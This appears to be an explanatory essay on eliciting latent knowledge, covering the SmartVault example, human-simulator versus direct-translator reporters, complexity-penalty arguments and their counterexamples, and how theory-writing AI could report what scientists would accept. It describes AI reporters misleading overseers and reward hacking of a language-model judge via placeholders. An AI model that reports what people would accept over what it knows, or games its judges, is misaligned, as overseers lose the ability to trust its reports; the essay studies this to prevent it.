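# Will an AI's written scientific theories report what it knows or what people would accept?

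## Predictors, reporters and the two ways a reporter can answer

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including about things its trainers cannot observe. In statistics, a latent variable is a quantity or fact that is not observed and has to be inferred from observations. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave it its usual form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, add that "latent" is relative to an observer. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred it from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and stopped being latent for Johann Galle when he found it with a telescope in September 1846. In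 ELK, the relevant observer is whoever asks the questions.

The problem can arise for any system that tells people things they cannot check, including one that writes scientific theories. It is easiest to follow in the example Christiano and his co-authors chose, where the only question is whether a diamond is still in its place.

### The guarded diamond

The diamond sits in the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and of machinery that can stop a thief. No person can work all the machinery well enough, so an AI system does. The system is built around a predictor, a model that takes in recent camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People watch the predicted footage and judge whether the outcome looks good. A second model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure searches many action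 sequences for one whose predicted footage the second model scores highly.

The search selects plans by their footage. A plan that keeps the diamond on its pedestal scores well, but so does one that swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the camera a picture of an undisturbed room. Once the plans are too complicated to follow, people can judge them only by the footage. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, partly because a capable enough system might defeat all the sensors at once, and partly because they think it is dangerous for owners to be adding sensors to guard against their own security system.

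In these cases the predictor contains the missing information. Suppose a robber is about to tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond. If the predictor correctly forecasts that image because of the tampering, its computation must take the tampering into account, and in that sense the predictor "knows" about it. The authors say they have no formal definition of knowledge, but their informal criteria include that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and that this tracking improves the model's predictions.

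A reporter is the part of a system that turns the predictor's internal state into answers to people's questions. In the simplest version, it is an extra output on the predictor that reuses the predictor's computation of what is going on. If the reporter were reliable, people could ask it "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and reject every plan that involves tampering, without understanding how the tampering worked.

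Training a reporter requires questions with known answers, and easy cases are the natural source. In these cases a weak AI runs the vault, so people can follow everything it does and any tampering is crude enough to spot. People write down the right answers, and training adjusts the reporter until it reproduces them. The people training it hope the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI runs the vault and they can no longer follow what that AI does.

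### Two rules that fit the same answers

To find out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables ("Is the diamond in the room?", "What is the voltage on this wire?") with arrows showing which depend on which. Someone who observes a few of the variables can use the network to compute probabilities for the rest. Christiano and colleagues grant that real models and people are messier than this, but they need only a case that could happen.

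A direct translator is a reporter that finds what the predictor knows and puts it into human terms. The predictor first infers values for its own variables. For each human concept, the reporter then applies a function that computes the concept's value from those variables, and it uses the results to answer the question. Suppose the predictor has no variable for the diamond's location and instead tracks what occupies each point (x, y, z) in space. The function searches the points until it finds the diamond, then checks whether that point is inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, without using the predicted footage.

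A human simulator is a reporter that works out what a person would believe or accept and says that. It takes far less from the predictor: the earlier footage, the actions, and the footage that the predictor expects. From these it runs the inference that a person would run, and it answers with whatever the person would have concluded. A post that Christiano wrote earlier in 2021, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, has a formula for an idealized version of this rule:

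HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here q is the question, s is a possible state of the world, O(s) is what an observer would see in that state, and ω is what the observer actually sees. The formula takes the probabilities a person would assign to the states of the world after seeing ω, and answers q from those. What really happened affects the answer only through ω, so two histories that produce the same footage must get the same answer. In similar notation, the direct translator computes Answer(q, T(z)), where z is the predictor's internal state and T translates it into human terms.

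The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, an account of a contest ARC held in early 2022, gives such a pair of histories. The diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, but the footage is identical. The table below compares that pair (first and last rows) with two thefts that people can detect. In each case, the question is whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

| What happens | What the camera shows | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
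|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries it off in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber hides the theft behind a painted screen, which later rips | The diamond, then a torn screen | No | No | No |
| A robber hacks the camera without a trace and takes the diamond | The diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

Training can include the first three rows, because people get them right. Both reporters also answer those rows correctly, so their perfect scores don't distinguish them. They give different answers in the last row, where people are wrong, but training can't include that row because nobody can supply the correct answer for a theft that nobody can detect.

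The direct translator and the human simulator score equally well when the training answers are flawless, but flawed answers favor the human simulator. If the training set includes an undetected theft and someone marks the diamond as safe, the human simulator repeats the mistake and the direct translator is penalized for answering correctly. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains for lay readers that error-free answers remove the reward for repeating people's mistakes but give the AI no reason to prefer the truth over what the questioner believes. Christiano and colleagues consider human error easier to solve than the tie. Trainers could, for instance, penalize only answers that are unambiguously worse than an alternative. And if a reporter can learn the honest rule from 10,000 examples, training can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. They mostly don't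 pursue human error further, because the tie remains even when the answers are perfect.

Christiano had asked which rule training would find earlier in 2021, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, where he called the honest rule the "intended policy" and its rival the "instrumental policy". He had the impression that a large share of optimistic machine learning researchers expected smart enough models to generalize in the intended way. This view has some merit, because the predictor already contains an understanding of the situation, and putting it into words may be the natural way to answer. But a system that already has to predict people can reuse that ability to guess their answers, whereas it may have to learn from scratch how to translate its own understanding into words.

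According to *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a "human simulator" need not be trying to look good to anyone, though some readers have taken the name to mean a flatterer. It is a reporter that has learned to reason its own way to an answer, much as a person would, instead of looking the answer up in the predictor. This fits the training answers, which came from human reasoning, but it goes wrong on harder questions because the reporter lacks the predictor's knowledge. On this view, trainers should care about the reporter's structure first and its objective second. Christiano's "instrumental policy" was a wider category that included any policy that games the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). The table is the same on either account. The difference matters more for remedies, because aiming to answer correctly would not help a reporter that never consults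 the predictor.

### The builder and the breaker

ARC's research method is a game between a builder and a breaker, and the argument so far has been one round of it. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a test case, which specifies how the predictor might work internally and how people might answer questions. The builder then describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce instead. The builder may object that the case is implausible and ask for details. If the objection succeeds, the breaker has to find another case; otherwise, the builder has to find another strategy.

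For the breaker to win, Christiano and colleagues require that the model underst
s the question, that its answer is plainly wrong about something concrete, and that it knows better, so a quibble is not enough. The clearest sign that a model knows better is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

The Alignment Research Center rejects a strategy if it finds one plausible counterexample, because it wants a strategy that succeeds however the predictor works internally. Its researchers fear that methods adequate for human-level AI could fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and little time to find replacements. The center acknowledges that a test this strict may miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models, but the test also lets researchers reject most ideas without building anything. A counterexample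 shows that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail in practice. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

In the next round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then supply the answers for training. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, but the observer checks only numbers 12, 90 and 17 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that does the best inference it can using human concepts, and so in effect checks all hundred. This reporter fails only later, when an attack exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows.

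The builder next proposes having AI assistants teach people more science, so that there are fewer such facts. The breaker answers that training a network on data may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than science. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, the system that predicts protein shapes, with a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second might well take much more compute to train. People with the same amount of compute would then always understand less than the predictor does.

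Finally, the builder proposes imitative generalization, a speculative technique that searches directly for the change to the human picture of the world that would let people predict best. But the picture that predicts best may not include the concepts of diamonds or robbers.

### Ontology mismatch

In this literature, an ontology is the set of things and properties that a model reasons with. An ontology mismatch occurs when the predictor's concepts do not match human concepts. In *ARC's first technical report*, published with the 2021 work, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) named the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

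The textbook example of a mismatch is a predictor that models atoms while people think in terms of solid objects. A predictor can also work at a higher level than people do, forecasting society from principles that don't mention what individuals want. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a third possibility, a predictor that uses a tangle of useful regularities people would not recognize as concepts. They cite large language models, in which researchers can make out only some of the internal structure.

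Translation can have right and wrong answers even when the human concept is a poor one. Suppose an AI knows that viruses cause influenza, but people attribute it to miasma, or bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party. If they have influenza, the reporter should say that miasma was present, since that is the people's word for whatever produces this pattern of illness. If they were poisoned, it should not. The authors call this narrow elicitation, which requires correct answers to questions people can already pose but does not require the AI to teach anyone about germs. They concede that miasma is a borderline case because the notion is too vague to support a clean counterexample.

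### Description length and priors

If two reporters fit the training answers equally well, something other than fit has to decide between them. One candidate is simplicity, which researchers measure by description length, the number of bits needed to write something down. The idealized form is Kolmogorov complexity, which the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* defines as the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string on a fixed universal computer. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the list itself. A reporter's description length is likewise the number of bits needed to specify the rule by which it answers.

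A prior is a set of weights that one gives to hypotheses before seeing any data. Bayes' rule says how data change the weights. For a direct translator T, a human simulator H and training data D,

P(T | D) / P(H | D) = [P(D | T) / P(D | H)] × [P(T) / P(H)]

The first factor on the right compares how well the two reporters account for the data. Both do so perfectly, so that factor is 1, and the odds after training equal the odds before it. A common simplicity prior gives a hypothesis of L bits a weight proportional to 2^(−L). If the translator took 5,000 bits to specify and the simulator 5,010 (invented figures), this prior would favor the translator by 2^10, or about a thousand to one. If the lengths were swapped, it would favor the simulator by the same ratio.

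Actual training does not carry out this calculation. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce its error, is more likely to find some rules than others, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which of the two reporters it would find. Trainers can deliberately favor one kind of reporter by having training minimize the error plus a penalty, for instance on the reporter's complexity or computation time. If two reporters make the same errors, training then favors the one with the smaller penalty.

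## How a system that writes theories can report what people would accept

The SmartVault's reporter answers one question at a time. A theory writer is a reporter that instead produces a theory, a set of statements or equations that explain data. Christiano and colleagues discuss only answers, so applying their problem to theories extends their argument. The table shows what replaces each part of the problem.

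| Part | In the SmartVault | In a system that writes theories |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Forecasts camera footage from earlier footage and a plan | Forecasts instrument readings from the description of an experiment |
| Reporter | Answers questions about the vault | Writes a theory of what produces the readings |
| Question | Is the diamond still on the pedestal? | Why do the readings come out as they do? |
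| What people cannot observe | Where the diamond is | The causes behind the readings |
| Training signal | Answers that people wrote for cases they understood | Theories that people already hold, or people's ratings of new ones |
| Human simulator | Answers as a person would after seeing the footage | Writes the theory that a person would accept after seeing the readings |

The predictor can know more than the scientists even if both work from the same readings. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams data from its camera and its LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, to a human operator. The operator receives the same LiDAR points as the drone's AI but can't interpret them, so the AI may have much better guesses about the size and shape of nearby objects. A predictor trained on years of instrument readings could have the same advantage over the people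 who recorded them.

The training signal changes most. Trainers could copy the SmartVault method, take phenomena that people already understand, and reward the theory writer for reproducing the accepted explanation. If that explanation is correct, a direct translator and a human simulator both write it, so the reward again can't distinguish them. But developers who want new theories need a way to score theories whose truth nobody knows yet, and the obvious substitute is people's ratings, or a model that imitates them. A referee who rates a new theory usually can't look up the right answer, so the rating measures how acceptable the theory is. Where the referee would prefer a wrong theory to the predictor's own, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator.

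Researchers already train systems on acceptance, although these systems propose research ideas and don't explain a predictor's forecasts. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a method that uses citation counts to measure the scientific community's judgment. The researchers paired papers from the same field and year and trained a model, Scientific Judge, to pick the one with significantly more citations. They then used Scientific Judge's choices to reward a second model, Scientific Thinker, for the ideas it proposed. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026), a model trained on a learned reward for impact outscored both a baseline and a model trained only to imitate examples. Every AI evaluator ranked it highest, including GPT-5.1, which scored much more strictly than GPT-4.1. This result is good evidence that such training moves a model's output toward what judges favor,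 but weaker evidence that the ideas were better, because the evaluators were also judges.

A model can get a high score from a judge with very little content. *Debate as Reward* (2026) reports numerous forms of reward hacking during training, where a model raises its score without doing the task better. In one form, the generated ideas contained placeholders. The judge was a language model whose input included the abstract of the real paper, so the placeholders prompted it to fill in the missing content.

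*Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) describes a system called THEORIZER that has written 2,856 theories from 13,744 papers. It extracts relevant findings from the papers and gives them to a language model, which writes and refines the theories. THEORIZER therefore starts from what scientists have published, not from the internal state of a model that forecasts measurements. If such a model had also learned from scientific papers, a system that translated its internal state into theories could take a shortcut by reporting what people think. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* mentions the possibility that a predictor contains this kind of information and that it is easier to translate than the predictor's information about the world.

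### An invented example: the yield meter

Suppose a chemical plant tries a new catalyst. Nobody can see inside the reactor, so the plant relies on a meter to measure the yield, the amount of product the reactor is making. The meter's readings go up when the operators add the catalyst. A predictor trained on the plant's records forecasts the readings well. This example and all its numbers are invented.

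According to theory A, the catalyst raises the yield. The plant's chemists accept this theory because catalysts often raise yields and the meter has been reliable. But theory A predicts the meter's readings poorly. The readings jump within seconds after the catalyst arrives, before the reaction could have made more product, and they drop whenever a fan clears the air around the meter.

According to theory B, vapor from the catalyst makes the meter read high, and the yield has not changed. B takes longer to write down because it has to describe how the vapor spreads and how the meter responds to it. It explains both the jump and the fan, and it is the explanation the predictor relies on.

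Theory C is theory A with patches. According to C, the catalyst raises the yield, does so at once, does so less while the fan is running, and so on for all the plant's normal operating conditions. With enough patches, C predicts the same readings as B. It is longer than B because it needs a separate clause for each effect that the vapor explains.

| Theory | What happens to the yield | Bits to write the theory | Bits of data left unexplained | Total bits |
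|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | It rises | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |
| B | It stays the same | 1,500 | 3,500 | 5,000 |
| C | It rises | 2,500 | 3,500 | 6,000 |

The unexplained bits are those still needed to record the readings exactly once the theory is known. Their number is −log₂ P(D | theory), where P(D | theory) is the probability the theory gives the readings D, so a theory that forecasts better leaves fewer bits. Even B leaves 3,500, because the meter is noisy.

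A direct translator writes B, while a human simulator writes A if its trainers judge theories only by plausibility. If they also compare each theory with the readings, A does badly, and training favors a human simulator that writes C, which keeps the conclusion the chemists already hold and adds whatever the readings require. As in the vault, this can happen without any wish to deceive, if the theory writer reasons from the readings as a chemist would and never consults what the predictor worked out about the vapor.

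### Honest, true and persuasive theories

An honest theory is a written theory stating the explanation the predictor itself relies on, as far as human terms allow, which in the example is B. By the informal criteria for knowledge that Christiano and colleagues use, some feature of the predictor's computation should track the vapor and improve its forecasts. Another of their criteria is that the model's output should do much better in the real world than in an imagined one where the rival answer is correct. If the rival is A, the catalyst in the imagined plant does raise the yield and gives off no vapor. The readings there would climb slowly, so the predictor's forecast of a sudden jump would be wrong.

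That comparison can't rule out C, because the readings would be the same if C were correct. Only the way the predictor makes its forecasts can distinguish B from C. The predictor is using B if it computes a single quantity that spreads from the catalyst, thins out when the fan runs and adds to the reading, and C if it keeps a list of adjustments to the yield.

Matching the predictor's behavior is therefore not enough to make a theory honest. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training language models so that their descriptions of their own behavior agree with that behavior, and list scientific hypothesis generation as a possible use. A check for this agreement would catch a theory writer that wrote A, since the predictor's forecasts contradict A, but it would pass C.

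An honest theory can be false. If the real cause were a faulty power supply in the meter, B would be an honest report of the predictor's mistake. Friedl and colleagues define honesty, which concerns a system's beliefs, separately from truthfulness, and prove conditions under which the two coincide. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call predictions "honest" if they are calibrated and made without regard to the answer's effects. They accept that such predictions can be wrong when data or computing power is short or the prior is bad.

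A theory can also be true without describing how the predictor makes its forecasts. A theory writer might copy the correct explanation from a chemistry textbook while the predictor uses a crude rule of thumb. Readers would learn something true about chemistry but get the wrong idea of when the predictor is likely to fail.

Whether a theory is persuasive depends on its readers. Theory A is persuasive because the chemists trust their meter, and theory B might become persuasive after one bad experience with catalyst vapor. Bengio and colleagues propose a design that distinguishes acceptance from truth in the data. It records a published theory as a claim that someone made, and treats the truth of the claim as a separate, unobserved variable.

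The words "as far as human terms allow" account for ontology mismatch, which is harder to handle for theories than for answers. Narrow elicitation concerns only questions that people can already ask, but a theory has to explain why something happens, which may take concepts that people don't have. Still, any theory implies answers to some plain questions, such as "Did the yield go up?", and those answers set a minimum standard. A and C both imply that the yield went up, while in the predictor's own computation it stayed the same.

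### How the theory connects to the predictions

Developers can connect a theory to a system's predictions in two ways. They can build an opaque predictor, which makes all the forecasts, and add a separate theory writer that reads its internal state. Or they can build a system that computes its predictions from the written theory.

With a separate theory writer, the forecasts don't depend on the text. If the plant's report contains A in place of B, the predictor still forecasts the same readings with the same accuracy. The only training pressure on the theory therefore comes from whoever scores it. The ELK failure is clearest in this arrangement, because the system can use the right explanation to make excellent forecasts while publishing a different one.

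If the system has to compute its predictions from the written theory, replacing B with A adds 6,100 bits of unexplained data, and anyone who tracks the system's accuracy will notice. Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it, fits this description at least in outline. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a world model that generates theories to explain data, together with an inference machine that answers questions. The 2026 version by Bengio and colleagues has an Explainer, which proposes explanatory statements whose probabilities are used in the prediction. Computing predictions from the written theory would not by itself exclude C, which predicts as well as B.

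A predictor that reads a theory may not use it. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much an AI agent's explanations help a language model forecast the results of experiments. In one of their studies, each experiment was a change to a small model that predicts how molecules behave in one of 12 laboratory assays. The language model estimated how much the change would raise or lower the small model's accuracy score. It was given a description of the change, either alone, with the explanation written for that case, or with an explanation written for another case.

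The average error was 0.02056 with the description alone, 0.02041 with the matching explanation and 0.02023 with the borrowed one. The explanations had a much larger effect on agreement. Two forecasts of the same experiment differed by 64.5% less with the matching explanation and by 59.1% less with the borrowed one. The borrowed explanations were still relevant, because they concerned the same change in a run with a different random seed. The small difference in error between having the matching explanation and having none is therefore more informative than the comparison between the two explanations.

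The forecaster could use a good explanation when it got one. In a separate test, the researchers wrote out a known mechanism themselves, and the forecaster's error fell by 2.60 percentage points. Ning and colleagues conclude that the predictive value of the agents' own explanations remains unconfirmed, which is weaker than finding that they have none. The study did not examine whether the explanations were honest. It did find that they made forecasts more repeatable with no confirmed gain in accuracy, and a reader could easily mistake that consistency for understanding.

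### What the readings can decide

Theories A and B predict different readings, so the readings can decide between them. In the notation used earlier for the two reporters,

P(D | B) / P(D | A) = 2^(9,600 − 3,500) = 2^6,100

The chemists may have strongly favored A at first, but a factor that large would outweigh almost any initial preference. For B and C, the same calculation gives 2^0, or 1. Another year of readings from normal operation would leave it at 1, because the two theories predict the same readings and differ only on the yield, which nobody observes.

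Friedl and colleagues describe the same limit from the trainers' side. A training objective cannot depend directly on a variable that the developers don't observe. In their diagrams, arrows show what influences what. A diagram of the plant would have one arrow from the yield to the readings and another from the readings to a theory's score, but none directly from the yield to the score. A theory writer that matches every reading would therefore get the same score whether or not it got the yield right.

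### The objection that people can test theories

A natural reply is that scientists can test a theory instead of taking it on trust. A single answer about a diamond leaves little to investigate, but a theory has consequences in many situations that people can check. The chemists could weigh the product, and they could open a bottle of the catalyst beside the meter while the reactor is empty. If B is right, the product will weigh the same as before and the meter will still read high in the second test. C covers only normal operation, so explaining these results would require new assumptions, perhaps that vapor raises the reading only when the reactor is empty and that the extra product evaporates before it reaches the scales. Most chemists would reject C well before accepting those assumptions.

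This reply is strong, because weighing the product turns the yield from a latent variable into an observed one, as Galle's telescope did for Neptune. Also, nobody designed the vapor to distort the meter's readings, whereas the SmartVault's search can pick a plan because it produces misleading camera footage. Cases like C should therefore be rarer in ordinary science than undetectable thefts are in the vault. The difference shrinks if the plant uses its predictor to search thousands of catalysts for the highest predicted readings, because that search favors any catalyst whose vapor inflates the readings, just as the vault's search favors a hacked camera.

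Tests settle only what somebody thinks to test, though. A chemist who suspected the meter would naturally weigh the product, but a report containing C gives no reason to suspect the meter. The chemists are like the vault observer who checked three of the camera's hundred weaknesses and missed the one that mattered. With a report containing B, they would have known which experiment to run, so an honest theory is most useful before the test.

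Friedl and colleagues imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. The station's anemometer, which measures wind, jams and always shows "no wind" afterward. If the trainers score the AI's answers against the jammed instrument, "no wind" earns full marks. If they score them against a different station, a capable system that learns of the fault instead estimates the wind from the first station's other measurements. A theory with many unobserved quantities would need an independent check, like the second station, on each of them, and Friedl and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to observe every fact they care about.

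Testing also takes time and money, and predictors may learn faster than laboratories can test. If training large networks becomes the best way to understand biology, as Christiano and colleagues imagine it might, many theories drawn from those networks could still be untested when people are deciding whether to act on them.

Trainers could put test results into the training signal, but the two kinds of theory writer would still score equally well, because a human simulator can learn to write what people would accept after seeing the tests. In the formula for the simulator's answer, ω would now include the weight of the product as well as the readings, and two worlds that match on both would still get the same theory. Each new test reduces the number of cases where the honest theory and the acceptable one differ, leaving only those that no test has covered.

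Experiments also test whether a theory is true, not whether the predictor relies on it. When people can test a claim, they usually only need to know whether it is true and can ignore where the theory came from. But if nobody can test the claim yet, the main reason to believe the theory is the system's record of accurate forecasts. That record supports only the explanation that produced the forecasts, so it gives no reason to believe a different one that the theory writer has written down.

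## The argument for penalizing complexity and its counterexamples

A direct translator and a human simulator can both fit correct training answers, but a complexity penalty might favor one over the other. In a system that writes theories, trainers could penalize the complexity of the reporter or of the theory it writes. Christiano and his co-authors consider only a penalty on the reporter, but one penalty can favor the direct translator while the other favors the human simulator.

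### Why the translator might be simpler

Christiano and colleagues begin by arguing that the human simulator must contain the person's whole picture of the world, including every concept and how the concepts depend on one another. It also needs a method of inference and a way to find the footage in the predictor's state. The direct translator leaves the reasoning to the predictor, so it needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. Its definition of "diamond", for example, need not include the fact that robbers want diamonds.

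If that makes the translator simpler, a penalty on complexity should favor it. Christiano and colleagues mention weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters toward zero during training, and early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted every detail. They expect the same counterexample to defeat nearly all such methods, so they don't choose between them.

Trainers could strengthen the proposal by building a separate reporter for each kind of question, such as which places contain diamonds, or even for one fixed question. The translator would then be simpler, because it would have only a few concepts to define. The simulator would get only slightly simpler, because a person's answer about the diamond can draw on everything the person believes about cameras, robbers and screens.

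### How translation can become the longer rule

The counterexample relies on a difference in how the two reporters' lengths grow. The simulator's length depends on the size of a person's picture of the world, which stays the same however large the predictor becomes. The translator's length depends on how much the predictor's concepts differ from the person's, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper bound on that difference.

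Their example is a reporter that outputs the number of people in a room. If the predictor represents solid bodies, the translator needs a rule for recognizing a person among them. If the predictor represents molecules, the translator also needs a rule for grouping molecules into bodies. Atoms would add another layer, and fields another. Eventually the translation takes more bits than a complete model of a person, and the penalty then favors the simulator, even if the reporter answers only this one question.

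Christiano and colleagues grant that the example isn't very realistic, and that nobody could add layers forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. They take present-day networks more seriously, because their inner workings already look complicated enough to make translation long. But they allow that large language models may think mostly in human concepts that researchers haven't located yet. In that case translation would be short and the penalty might well work.

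The translator can also be longer than the simulator by any amount, but it can be shorter by at most the simulator's length, because it can't take fewer than zero bits.

### Predictors that already model people

A predictor of human writing already contains a model of people, because it couldn't predict what they write without one. Christiano pointed out in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that the simulator can reuse this model, rather than supply its own as we have assumed so far. The simulator then adds only the description length of a pointer, which is an instruction to find the predictor's model of the trainers and copy out what they would say.

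*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (Hubinger, 2021) writes both reporters as short programs that differ in one function. In each program, a world model produces statements about the input and a deduction procedure derives further statements from them. The honest function, f+, has to encode what words mean, because it turns the question into a logical statement, finds the answer among the deductions and puts it back into words. The mimicking function, f−, doesn't have to encode meanings, because it treats the question as a string of characters and looks for a deduction about what a person would reply to that string.

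The table uses invented lengths in bits: 100,000 for a model of a person and 2,000 for a pointer to one.

| Predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator | Reporter the penalty favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains no people; concepts close to ours | 30,000 | 100,000 | Translator |
| Contains no people; concepts far from ours | 150,000 | 100,000 | Simulator |
| Contains people; concepts close to ours | 30,000 | 2,000 | Simulator |

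In the last row, the complexity penalty favors the simulator even without a large ontology mismatch. That row matters most for systems that write theories. A predictor trained only on the chemical plant's meter readings has no model of chemists, so a simulator would have to include one. If developers also train the predictor on journals and laboratory notebooks, it will probably learn what chemists find convincing. This broader training would make the predictor more useful for science, but it would also make the simulator simpler, because the simulator could reuse what the predictor had learned about chemists.

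The same journals contain a lot of information about what words mean, which the translator might reuse. Hubinger finds it very plausible that a world model containing people would save all the extra bits f+ needs, although that would only make f+ as simple as f−. He also describes two cases where it wouldn't. If the world model represents people as neurons, f+ can't easily read word meanings from it. If it represents how people reason in words, it includes their mistakes, and the simplest way to reuse the meanings is to copy the mistakes too, which would make the translator behave just like f−.

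### The two-head scheme

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had proposed a way to offset the complexity that honest answering adds, and Hubinger worked on it with him. The simulator adds little complexity because it gets its knowledge of language from the model of people. A model with f+ contains that knowledge twice, once in f+ and once in its model of people. Christiano's idea was to count it only once when penalizing complexity.

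The scheme trains a model with two heads, or outputs, one computing f+ and the other f−. It also splits the model's parameters into two groups. The group θ1 contains both heads and the whole world model except the part that describes people, where it leaves a gap. The group θ2 fills the gap. The prior generates a model in two steps:

1. Draw θ1 from an ordinary simplicity prior.
2. Draw θ2 from the same prior, and keep redrawing until the two heads give the same answers to all the training questions.

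Only then does training compare the model with the correct answers.

Step 2 redraws θ2 whenever the heads disagree, which rules out candidates describing people who use language wrongly. If a candidate describes people who say "yes" when they mean "no", f− outputs "yes" while f+ outputs the true answer, so the heads disagree. Suppose a random draw passes this test with probability 2^(−30,000). Each surviving candidate is then 2^30,000 times as probable, so it takes 30,000 fewer bits to specify. If writing f+ into θ1 took 30,000 bits, this reduction fully offsets them.

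Let L(x) be the length of x in bits, W the world model without people, H the correct model of people, and s the saving from the agreement test. Then

honest model = L(W) + L(f+) + L(f−) + L(H) − s

human simulator = L(W) + L(f−) + L(H)

and the honest model costs L(f+) − s more. The next table fills in the invented figures.

| Part | Human simulator | Two heads, no agreement test | Two heads with the test |
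|---|---|---|---|
| World model without people | 900,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Model of people | 100,000 | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| f− | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| f+ | 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 1,002,000 | 1,032,000 | 1,002,000 |

Even when everything works, the scheme only produces a tie. Hubinger aims for no more than that, and leaves giving f+ an advantage to a separate step in Christiano's proposal. The count also assumes that dividing the parameters between θ1 and θ2 in the right way adds almost no complexity. Hubinger calls this assumption suspect and can't justify it.

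### Whether the saving covers the cost

The main dispute is whether s equals L(f+). The argument that they are equal is that the agreement test specifies how people use language, and f+ contains the same information. Hubinger tests this argument by looking for a dishonest model that has a smaller complexity penalty than the honest one.

His attacks exploit the test. The prior doesn't count discarded draws toward a model's complexity, so θ1 can impose any condition on θ2 and add only the complexity of describing that condition. Requiring f+ and f− to agree doesn't help a simulator, but the simulator can move its whole world model into θ2 and use θ1 to require that the world model be logically consistent. Most random world models fail that requirement, so imposing it reduces the complexity of specifying the correct one.

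The honest model can test for consistency as well as agreement, but this doesn't reduce the number of bits needed to specify f+, because f+ is in θ1, which is drawn from the prior before any test applies. Consistency may also already determine part of how people use language, so agreement would save fewer bits. Suppose consistency saves each model 50,000 bits and agreement then saves only 20,000 more. The simulator now needs 952,000 bits and the honest model 962,000.

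The simulator can impose a stronger condition, that its world model predict one half of every training input from the other half. Hubinger thinks this might determine most of the world model, probably including all of natural language, so the agreement test would save almost nothing.

One response is to run the test on all possible inputs, so that the prior contains no information about the training set. But people would answer many of those questions wrongly, and an honest head should disagree with their wrong answers. The test therefore has to apply only to questions the person understands, and the model of the person in θ2 determines which those are. If θ2 describes someone who understands nothing, the test never applies and the model passes, an attack Hubinger calls "rocks for brains". Such a person takes very few bits to describe, so passing is no longer rare and s falls to almost zero.

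Another attack makes the modeled people avoid complicated situations. For example, if they never choose to live for a million years, the model doesn't have to work out what they would say at that age. Hubinger found a modification that doubles the penalty for this trick, but that might not be enough.

He thinks the training-data attack essentially defeats the original scheme and the rocks-for-brains attack essentially defeats the revised one. He sees a possible repair, a test restricted to "basic" facts that one could specify without mentioning people, but he doesn't construct it. These arguments concern an idealized prior, and neither side ran any training. Gradient descent might never find these tricks, but it might not find the honest solution either. More recently, Friedl and colleagues studied ELK through feedback and showed that correct feedback can, in some circumstances, give a system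 an incentive to answer honestly.

A reader commenting on Hubinger's post raised an objection that applies directly to theories. "How many chairs are in this room?" has one honest answer, but "How should I go about designing a chair?" has many, and choosing between them means deciding what the questioner would find relevant. If f+ has to give the same answer as a person on questions like that, it seems to need to predict the person, which f− already does. Christiano replied that a system could handle relevance separately, for instance through a debate over which answer is better, while f+ supplied the model's beliefs on closed questions. The reader thought this only moved the problem to whether the debate's judge was honest.

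"Why do the readings jump when we add the catalyst?" is also an open question, because a true answer could describe the vapor, the meter's electronics or the layout of the building, in any amount of detail. Checking theories through the closed questions they answer, such as whether the yield rose, looks more practical than having two heads write the same theory.

### Penalizing the theory

A penalty on the theory works differently. Imagine that someone at the plant has to send the meter's records to a colleague in as few bits as possible. The sender can first transmit a theory and then transmit whatever the colleague still needs to reconstruct the readings exactly. This is a two-part code, and its total length is

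L(theory) + L(data given theory)

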